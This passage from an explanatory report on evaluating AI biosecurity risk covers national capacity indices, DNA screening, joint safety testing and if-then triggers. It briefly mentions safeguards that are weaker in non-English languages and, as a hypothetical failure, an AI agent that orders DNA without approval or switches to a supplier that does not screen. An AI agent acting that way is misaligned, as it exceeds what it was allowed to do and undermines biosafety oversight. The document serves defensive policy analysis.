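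### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (SCAF; Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to measure whether a country has adapted to AI. It takes its method from disaster research, where analysts first define the qualities that help a society withstand a shock and then choose measurable indicators for each.

The first step is to choose the risks, in this case cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Laboratory accidents are not included, so an evaluator concerned with biosafety would have to add indicators such as inspection rates, trained biosafety staff and incident reporting. The next step is to sort the indicators into three categories.

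| Category | What it measures | Chemical and biological indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Hospital capacity, population health and density, extremist groups, available weapons materials and expertise; also income, state capacity, democracy and peace |
| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover just after a shock | Emergency plans and services, disease surveillance, protective equipment standards, stockpiles of medicines and vaccines, trained responders and specialists |
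| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over the medium and long term | Preparedness planning, checks on purchases of biological materials (including synthesis screening), threat sharing, protection of health infrastructure, citizen preparedness, AI-assisted detection |

The categories overlap. Hospital beds are a background condition, but they also determine how many patients a country can treat in an emergency. Biological expertise counts as a vulnerability because an attacker might use it, but also as coping capacity when responders use it, so the same expertise could move a country's score in both directions. Gandhi and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would occur if a society did not respond at all, but decided it would be too hard to measure.

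Data can come from questionnaires completed by officials, the judgement of outside experts, published statistics, or a mixture. Officials have a reason to rate their own country generously, and statistics may be old or measure something slightly different from what the evaluator wants. The results can be scores or labels such as "high readiness".

Gandhi and colleagues suggest two main uses for the results. Governments could use them to decide where to invest. Before release, developers could use them to choose which tests to run, or to set stricter refusals in less prepared countries. Stricter refusals have a serious drawback for biosafety. The technician with nobody else to ask probably works in a country with a low score, and would get the least help from the model. A developer could instead respond to a low score by improving the model's safety advice in that country's languages.

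Country scores are also of limited use for an open-weight release, which can't be adjusted for each country. The developer would have to consider how the least prepared country would cope, which an average across countries doesn't show.

### Australia as a test case

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected the data to be public. They did not calculate an overall score. Much of their biological data came from the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates 195 countries on preparedness for infectious disease. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit launched the index in 2019. The rankings in these selected findings come from it.

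| Category | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.50 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Vulnerability | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Vulnerability | Health system capacity | 72.2% | 5th in the world |
| Coping capacity | Disease surveillance and reporting | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| Coping capacity | Queensland hospitals surveyed that had recently trained for a chemical or biological incident | 2 of 6 | None given |
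| Adaptive capacity | Dual-use research and responsible science | 50% | 2nd in the world |

The 2.50 in the first row counts only beds in public hospitals, according to *Public hospitals and beds* from AIHW, the national health statistics agency, so the country appears to have little more than half the usual number. AIHW's *Hospitals and average available beds* gives a fairer comparison, with 3.9 beds per 1,000 people in public and private hospitals in 2017–18, against an OECD average of 4.7. Australia was therefore about 17% below the average, not 46%. An evaluator who relied on the first figure might recommend building hospitals when the money would do more good elsewhere.

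The last row needs even more care. The GHS Index (2021) country report for Australia lists the questions behind its 50%. Australia gets full marks on three questions about oversight of dangerous research: whether the government has assessed what research is under way, whether a law requires oversight, and whether an agency is responsible. It gets zero on the fourth because no law required sellers to screen synthetic DNA. A score of 50% would be consistent with the three oversight questions together counting as much as the screening question.

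Australia's score was enough for second place because almost every other country scored close to zero. The GHS Index's *Australia* (2021), a summary of the country's results, gives a world average of 2.6. That is about what the average would be if ten of the 195 countries had Australia's score and the other 185 had zero. Australia had no screening requirement, but a reader who saw only its ranking would probably assume that it had the problem under control.

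The marks for oversight are also generous. The GHS Index report quotes an Australian government review as stating that the relevant scheme "does not currently directly monitor dual use", although experts must vet research on the listed pathogens. Australia scores 50 for biosafety because it has rules and an agency to enforce them but no standard national training. Both scores mostly reward documents, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, points out that having rules is only one step. Much of the evidence for these scores dates from late 2020, so an evaluator should now recheck each answer.

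Two other entries show how much the results depend on the evaluator's choices. SCAF uses Australia's 61.1% for health supply chains as evidence about stockpiles, but omits the country's score of zero on a separate indicator, medical countermeasures and personnel deployment. The team also reports a B− from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for how Australia's emergency plan compares with NATO doctrine, but doesn't give the marking criteria or an expert's grade for comparison.

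Despite these weaknesses, the exercise identified specific gaps. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that Australia could improve its stockpiles and supply chains, its checks on purchases of biological materials, and its training for chemical and biological emergencies. A ministry could act on any of these without knowing the country's overall score.

### The missing baseline

Gandhi and colleagues found their results hard to interpret because they had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. The rankings they borrowed partly filled this gap, but a ranking only compares countries with each other, so a country can rank first and still be badly prepared.

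For some indicators, an evaluator can set an absolute standard, such as sellers screening every DNA order. For others, the best available comparison may be with similar countries or with the same country a few years earlier. But a country's own trend can mislead. Australia's score for trade and travel restrictions fell from 100 in 2019 to 25 in 2021 because the index deducts points for closing borders during an outbreak. Australia had closed its borders to COVID-19, and had one of the lowest death rates among wealthy countries in the pandemic's first year. An evaluator could count the closure as a failure of international cooperation or a success in coping with the pandemic, depending on what the evaluation was meant to measure.

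### How weights decide a ranking

Combining the categories into one number causes a further problem. In this invented example, two countries have scores out of 100, with vulnerability reversed so that a higher score is better.

| | Vulnerability (reversed) | Coping capacity | Adaptive capacity | Average with equal weights | Average if the first counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
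| Country B | 55 | 70 | 60 | 61.7 | 60 |

B leads if the categories count equally, and A leads if vulnerability counts for half and the others for a quarter each. To find where the order changes, let w be the weight on vulnerability and split the rest equally between the other two. Then

A = 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w

B = 55w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 10w

The two are equal when w, the weight on vulnerability, is 0.375. Raising w from 33% to 38% therefore puts A ahead, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those weights.

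An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the scores, report how much the weights could change without altering the ranking, and always publish the score for each category. A ministry preparing for an outbreak next month would care most about A's score of 40 for coping capacity, which neither average shows, because even high-scoring long-term policies would not help patients that soon.

### Did the GHS Index predict COVID-19 outcomes?

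Even with a baseline and agreed weights, a score is useful only if it is related to real harm. SCAF is too new for anyone to have checked this. The GHS Index, which supplied much of SCAF's data, came out in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic put it to a severe test.

Early studies found that the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries responded to COVID-19. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and testing up to 15 May 2020. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands held the top three places on the index but came 32nd, 35th and 36th in performance. New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, performed best, followed by Australia, which the index had placed fourth. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues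 (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected the disease or how many people died.

But the data behind the performance ranking were poor. Abbey and colleagues list a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible, and rates below 1% for Britain, Spain and the Netherlands, which probably reflect missing records. Recoveries made up a quarter of each country's result. The ranking also covered only the start of the pandemic. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that in major EU countries and Britain, higher index scores were correlated with more deaths per person early on (0.52), but with fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

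Later studies did not settle the matter. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which examined deaths. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no clear relationship. These add up to 13 because one study, which found that the relationship reversed during the pandemic, is counted twice. The counts also give careful and crude analyses the same weight.

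Most comparisons have two known biases. Countries with good laboratories and records score well on the index and also count more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations, which the disease hit hardest. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, addressed both in a study of 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, and compared them with what the United States' death rate at each age would have produced:

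ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

where uᵢ is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group i and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. Take two invented countries with 11 million people and 50,000 excess deaths each, and suppose the US rates are 0.1% for people under 65 and 1.5% for older people. If one million people in the first country are over 65, it would expect 25,000 deaths, so its ratio is 2. If three million in the second are over 65, it would expect 53,000, so its ratio is 0.94. The death tolls are the same, but the second country did much better for its age.

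Adjusting for age changed the correlation between index scores and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. After allowing for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

There are still good reasons for caution. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. They note that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back the problem of under-counting. But the estimates they preferred partly use a country's characteristics, such as the quality of its health care, to fill gaps in death records, which could create some of the association. Some of the researchers also work for NTI, which co-produces the index. Even at face value, a correlation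 of −0.39 means the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

The index's "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness, social inclusion and infrastructure, correlated more strongly with the ratio (−0.59) and was the only category that remained associated with fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates. Of the indicators closest to AI and laboratory safety, dual-use research oversight had no significant association with deaths, and neither did biosafety once the team allowed for income. Laboratory rules do little about a virus that is already spreading, so COVID-19 provides no evidence for or against them.

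I think the index gives some indication of how well a country will withstand a pandemic, mostly because it reflects how well the country works in general. It should not be used to predict small differences between countries, and nobody has tested whether it predicts laboratory accidents. A better test for biosafety would compare countries' scores with how quickly they found and contained past laboratory infections.

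### Different rules for DNA sellers

The screening question in Australia's assessment also matters to its neighbours, because DNA suppliers ship across borders. Screening rules vary widely. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary, while US requirements have applied mainly to buyers with federal funding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. At the time of the index's review, Australia controlled imports of dangerous organisms but had no equivalent rule for sellers of synthetic DNA.

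Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily where no law requires it, so an evaluator should look at a country's suppliers as well as its laws. If suppliers that screen handle 90% of orders worldwide, an honest researcher who chooses a supplier by price or delivery time has roughly a 90% chance of having an order checked. Someone who wants to avoid the check will look for one that doesn't screen. The 90% figure is a reasonable guide to how often screening could catch an honest mistake, but it greatly overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

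A country can require its own laboratories, or at least those with public funding, to buy only from companies that screen, wherever those companies are, without waiting for its suppliers' governments to act. SCAF's indicator on purchasing standards would count such a rule, but the index's question about sellers would not. In the enzyme project described earlier, the rule would also stop the AI agent from switching to a cheaper supplier that doesn't screen.

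### Testing models together

Few countries can afford to test every new model themselves, and a developer has little reason to give early access to dozens of governments. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues noted that Britain's institute had not received leading models before release, reportedly in part because coordinating with several national institutes was difficult. Soon afterwards, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October, and then OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations included biological tasks.

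In November 2024, the EU and nine countries, including Australia, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. In the network's second joint exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker on average in languages other than English, which is relevant to laboratories outside the English-speaking world. None of the first three exercises focused on biology, but a biological version could check whether models refuse dangerous requests and give correct safety advice in each language.

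Joint testing cannot fully replace national capacity. Kenya is the only African member, and an institute's access still depends on developers, most of which are in other countries. Governments also disagree about how much to restrict. According to Özcan and colleagues, the declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular risks of advanced models. Sixty-four parties signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

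Countries also need local evaluations alongside shared test results. A shared test can show that a model gives poor containment advice in Swahili, but local evaluators have to find out how many Kenyan laboratories rely on that model and whether anyone there would notice the mistake.

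## Combining the findings into a decision

At the end of an evaluation, a team may know that a model gives poor containment advice in one language, that beginners who use it attempt more work, that the local biosafety committee takes two months to reply, and that the country has too few inspectors. The team can't add these findings up because they have no common unit, but the findings can still inform a decision about the model. Whoever controls access to it usually has four options.

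| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Release | The model adds little harm even in the weakest laboratory likely to use it |
| Add conditions | A specific measure would reduce the expected harm enough, and somebody can check and enforce it |
| Restrict | For some users, no enforceable measure would be enough |
| Wait | A named piece of evidence, due by a known date, could change the decision |

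A developer can make different decisions for different users. It might give immediate access to the well-run university from the opening example, but give the second laboratory access only after it appoints a biosafety officer. With an open-weight model, nobody can enforce conditions on a downloaded copy, so the developer can only release it, withhold it or wait. A developer that waits needs to set a date for the wait to end, because an open-ended wait restricts access without anyone having to justify it.

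### More work, with fewer mistakes

Suppose a developer is considering managed access for a research institute that wants an AI agent to plan its experiments. All the numbers here are invented. The institute carries out 1,000 risky procedures a year, 0.2% of them lead to an incident such as a spill, and staff fail to contain 10% of the incidents. Then

uncontained events = procedures × incident rate × uncontained share = 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year

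or one every five years. With the agent, the institute does 3,000 procedures, and good advice lowers the incident rate to 0.15%. But the same supervisors now have three times as much work to watch, and the uncontained share rises to 20%:

3,000 × 0.0015 × 0.20 = 0.9 a year

Each procedure is a quarter less likely to go wrong, but the number of uncontained events has risen 4.5-fold (3 × 0.75 × 2) because there are more procedures and supervisors are overstretched. An evaluator who tested only the agent's advice would correctly conclude that it prevents mistakes, but no test of the model would detect the extra volume or the strain on supervisors.

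Each level of evaluation helps fill in part of the formula. Model tests and user trials bear on the incident rate. Purchase records and a map of the workflow give the number of procedures, and drills and audits give the uncontained share. National findings bear on how often uncontained events lead to wider spread. If one in ten does so in a well-prepared country and three in ten do in a poorly prepared one, the institute would cause wider spread about once every 11 years in the first and once every four years in the second.

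### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the result with AI and changes a single input in each row.

| Change | Uncontained events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| The institute keeps to 1,000 procedures | 0.3 |
| The agent's advice does not reduce incidents (rate stays at 0.2%) | 1.2 |
| A better agent halves the incident rate to 0.075% | 0.45 |
| More supervisors bring the uncontained share back to 10% | 0.45 |

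Hiring supervisors helps as much as halving the agent's error rate, but neither brings the number of uncontained events back to 0.2. If the developer wants no more of these events than before, the institute could hire supervisors and limit itself to about 1,300 procedures a year. To do all 3,000, it would have to cut the uncontained share to 4.4%. The developer could write either option into the access agreement.

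Refusing access may not restore the old level. If the institute turns to an open-weight model that triples its work without reducing mistakes, the total will be 1.2, which is worse than granting access with no conditions. A developer should find out whether this is likely before relying on refusal.

The old level is not necessarily the right limit either, because three times as many experiments might bring a vaccine sooner. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis argue that governments should actively pursue the benefits as well as reduce the risks. An institute with more supervisors and 0.45 events a year could be a good trade-off, though its neighbours would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

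### Where multiplication misleads

The table treats the inputs as independent, but the uncontained share rose because the volume rose. If the institute went back to 1,000 procedures, its supervisors would presumably cope again. The total would then be 1,000 × 0.0015 × 0.10, or 0.15 a year, which is half the 0.3 in the table and lower than the total before AI. Limiting the volume therefore reduces the total by more than the table shows.

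Averages can hide a similar link. Suppose half the procedures take place on calm days, with an incident rate of 0.05% and an uncontained share of 5%, and half on rushed days, with 0.25% and 35%. The averages are still 0.15% and 20%, but the expected total is 1.35 events a year instead of 0.9, because incidents cluster on the days when staff are least able to contain them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, explain that multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This condition holds for an uncontained share taken from real incidents, but not for one taken from drills on randomly chosen days.

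An average can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one uncontained event in 1,000 starts an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, and the others harm nobody. The average is nine deaths a year, but almost every year would have none. Outbreaks would be more than a thousand years apart on average, and the institute would seem safe until the first one. The average also depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which no institute could estimate from its own records. Decision-makers should see the chance of a disaster separately from the average and set a separate limit for it.

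Even ordinary uncontained events are too rare to judge by experience. At an average of 0.9 a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−0.9), or 41%, so a first year without one is weak evidence that the arrangement works.

Finally, the total of 0.9 is less exact than it looks. If the institute might do between 2,000 and 4,000 procedures, with an incident rate between 0.1% and 0.3% and an uncontained share between 10% and 30%, the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.6. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the lowest value equals the level before AI, so the evaluator can't be certain that the total rose.

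Calculations about attacks are even less certain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a model with six inputs to estimate the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He put it at 0.15% without advanced AI help, and about 1% if AI crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without advanced AI help. The estimate of deaths also depends on the method. Multiplying his central estimates for the chance of an epidemic and the resulting deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, while his simulation, which uses the whole range of each input, gives 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and reached similar central estimates. But Righetti notes that experts can disagree widely even when they use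 similar models, citing laboratory accidents as an example.

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for AI companies from the same kind of formula, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They adjusted the result for how the developer releases the model. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

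The arithmetic is still useful for choosing between measures. In the invented institute, more supervision reduces the total at any values in the ranges, so the director can hire people without waiting for a better estimate. A better estimate is worth getting only when the decision depends on which values in the ranges are right.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Evaluators who cannot estimate a risk well can still agree on what would change their minds. An if-then plan pairs an observable development with a response prepared in advance. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such plans settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

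Several developers have made commitments of this type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a developer that promises stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

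*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a real use of a trigger. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and advised waiting. The trigger prevented a false alarm and would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

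Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with an action:

1. Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. The action is independent testing of models before deployment.
2. Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is watermarking and tracing for biological design tools.
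3. AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The action is wider screening by DNA suppliers and remote laboratories, and for the machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

These are sensible triggers, but some of the actions have to be in place before the triggers occur. Without tracing, for example, investigators may not be able to tell that AI designed a sequence. A response that depends on a new law also won't be ready in time. Panjabi notes that a Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January.

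### The capability stack and RAND's thresholds

Two recent frameworks develop if-then plans for biology. In *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger build on a 2025 report by the US National Academies and arrange AI-enabled biology in a "stack" of five layers: data, biological models, AI agents, automated laboratories, and public health response. Their main concern is what happens when layers combine. An agent that only suggests ideas needs little control, but it may need formal limits once it can order DNA or run robots.

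Their if-then plans include an evaluation between the trigger and the response. For instance, if design tools produce working molecules that look unlike any known sequence, evaluators first check whether current DNA screening can detect them. If it can't, suppliers and regulators improve the screening. Another example concerns a benefit. If AI greatly shortens the time from detecting a pathogen to having a candidate treatment, and evaluators confirm the gain, governments should arrange emergency partnerships that can use it safely.

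RAND's framework in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower subject, the hazardous capabilities of biological tools. It considers risk thresholds for them and maps each capability to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take in advance. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism links safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance can't respond in near real time. They therefore recommend assessing and reducing risks at the same time.

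The stack is better for deciding where to look because it covers combinations, like the one in the enzyme project, that a single-tool threshold would miss, but Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not validated thresholds and do not establish how severe or likely a risk is. RAND's approach suits an official who has to act quickly, provided the early responses are easy to reverse.

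Participants at a 2025 workshop of about 25 specialists strongly supported thresholds with predefined responses, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Their support doesn't show that such plans work, and Luhachack and colleagues list testing them in real settings as future research.

### A trigger that joins two findings

In both frameworks, the triggers are mostly technical developments, and institutions appear mainly in the response. The invented institute shows why a trigger should sometimes include an institutional finding too. A sample trigger might read:

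Two limits will take effect within five working days if the agent completes at least eight of ten simulated projects without human help and staff at an institute with managed access contain no more than 17 of 20 staged spills of coloured water. The developer will require a named supervisor to approve every run, and the biosafety committee will cap risky procedures at their level before AI. Both limits end when staff contain at least 19 of 20 spills in a new round of drills run by outsiders. A round that does not take place counts as a failure.

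The first finding suggests that the volume of work will rise, which may be fine if the institute can cope. The second suggests that the institute can't cope, which would justify training even without AI. Together, the findings justify limiting access.

Setting the trigger at three or more failures in 20 drills is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If staff fail to contain 10% of spills, they will still set off the trigger about 32% of the time, which would be a false alarm. If they fail to contain 20%, they will set it off 79% of the time. Requiring four failures would cut false alarms to 13% but detect the worse institute only 59% of the time. Three seems better here because the limits are temporary and the institute can lift them by passing new drills. An institute that still failed to contain 20% of spills would have only a 7% chance of passing.

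An early warning would also help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. The institute could similarly report two failed drills to its committee, giving it time to add supervisors before the limits apply.

### Who decides which harms count

The calculation counts only uncontained events. Choosing a different measure could lead to a different decision. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have no widely accepted list of AI's social impacts and disagree about the categories.

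*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper et al., 2024) argues that even a complete list of impacts would be a problem. Listing impacts side by side suggests that they are separate and that one can make up for another, and it usually leaves AI developers to decide how to balance them. The paper argues that impacts depend on the setting and that some have no common measure. One example is adding Indigenous languages to AI models. Evaluators may see a performance gap that more data would close, but some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities give priority to controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, and a better score doesn't compensate them for losing that control.

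Berman and colleagues want less effort to go into predicting harms and more into governance in which affected people take part and can hold others accountable. They would still use lists of impacts to help identify who should be involved. They do not explain how this governance would work in practice.

For the institute, their argument raises the question of whether getting a vaccine sooner can make up for a higher chance of infection among people who live nearby. The patients and the neighbours may be different people, and adding up their gains and losses hides this. But the institute still has to decide whether to do the extra work, so refusing to compare the two doesn't avoid the trade-off. A reasonable approach is to let neighbours, staff and patients help set limits first, such as no work with certain pathogens at that site, and then to calculate gains and losses only for options within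 those limits. Lu and Lewis also recommend public participation to clarify trade-offs. It takes time, and the people who attend meetings may not represent everyone at risk, though they represent them better than a developer in another country does.

### Objections to looking beyond the model

Socio-technical evaluation is slow compared with a benchmark that runs overnight. This is a serious drawback for uplift trials, which can take more than a year. It matters less for tests of institutions, since evaluators can stage 20 spills in a week and the results remain valid when a developer launches a new model. If-then plans also allow a developer to start with limited access while slower evidence comes in. The delay is a much bigger problem for open-weight models.

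Critics can also say that socio-technical claims are hard to falsify, because an evaluator can blame any accident on a weak safety culture and credit the absence of accidents to a strong one. Evaluators can address this by making predictions that could fail. In the invented institute, the evaluator predicts that the uncontained share will rise as supervisors take on more work. If the work triples and the share stays at 10%, the prediction was wrong and the case for a cap is weaker. Model tests are open to criticism too. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that the measurements used to evaluate generative AI generally lack scientific rigour. Predictions about whole societies are harder to check than predictions about one institute, and Berman and colleagues consider them unverifiable, which is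 a good reason to monitor what happens after release.

When an evaluation finds causes at every level, everyone can blame someone else, and the law may not settle who is responsible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) calls for biosecurity, insurance and legal specialists to work out together who is responsible if AI-enabled biology causes harm. Until they do, evaluators can name who is responsible for each measure, as they do for each check in a workflow map. The developer is responsible for the agent's advice and for granting access without checking the institute, the director for hiring supervisors, and the committee for the cap. Testing only the model would not make responsibility clearer, because it would leave out the supervisors.

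The most worrying objection is that developers could use society's defences to excuse weaker safeguards, for example by arguing that hospitals and disease surveillance would limit any outbreak. Evaluators should give credit only for tested defences, and should judge them in the least prepared place where people will use the model. They should also avoid counting the same defence repeatedly. If a country can handle two outbreaks at once, five developers can't each use that capacity to justify releasing a model that might cause one. For pandemic-scale harms, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate without relying on public health services to limit the damage.

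### When a model test is enough, and what to buy first

A model test is enough when no plausible finding about users or institutions would change the decision. This is true when there is convincing evidence that the model cannot do a dangerous task, or when it fails in a way that would be unacceptable anywhere, such as an agent ordering DNA without approval. If an open-weight model could clearly help an amateur cause a pandemic, the developer should withhold it, however well most laboratories are run. A model test is also enough to choose between two versions for the same users, provided both would lead to the same amount of work.

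An evaluator with little money should start with existing evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends beginning with published research and expert advice, red-teaming a model only if these sources leave important gaps, and then building automated tests from what the red-teamers find. For biological tools, a small ministry can check RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, or the earlier index that RAND and the Centre produced, for an existing assessment before paying for its own.

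The invented institute should begin with its purchase records, which would show within days how much risky work it does. It should then pay for drills, because the uncontained share is very uncertain and fairly cheap to measure. It should not try to confirm that the agent has lowered the incident rate from 0.2% to 0.15%. That would take about 86,000 procedures with the agent and as many without it, by the sample-size formula used for the laboratory trial. At 3,000 procedures a year, the first group alone would take almost 29 years.
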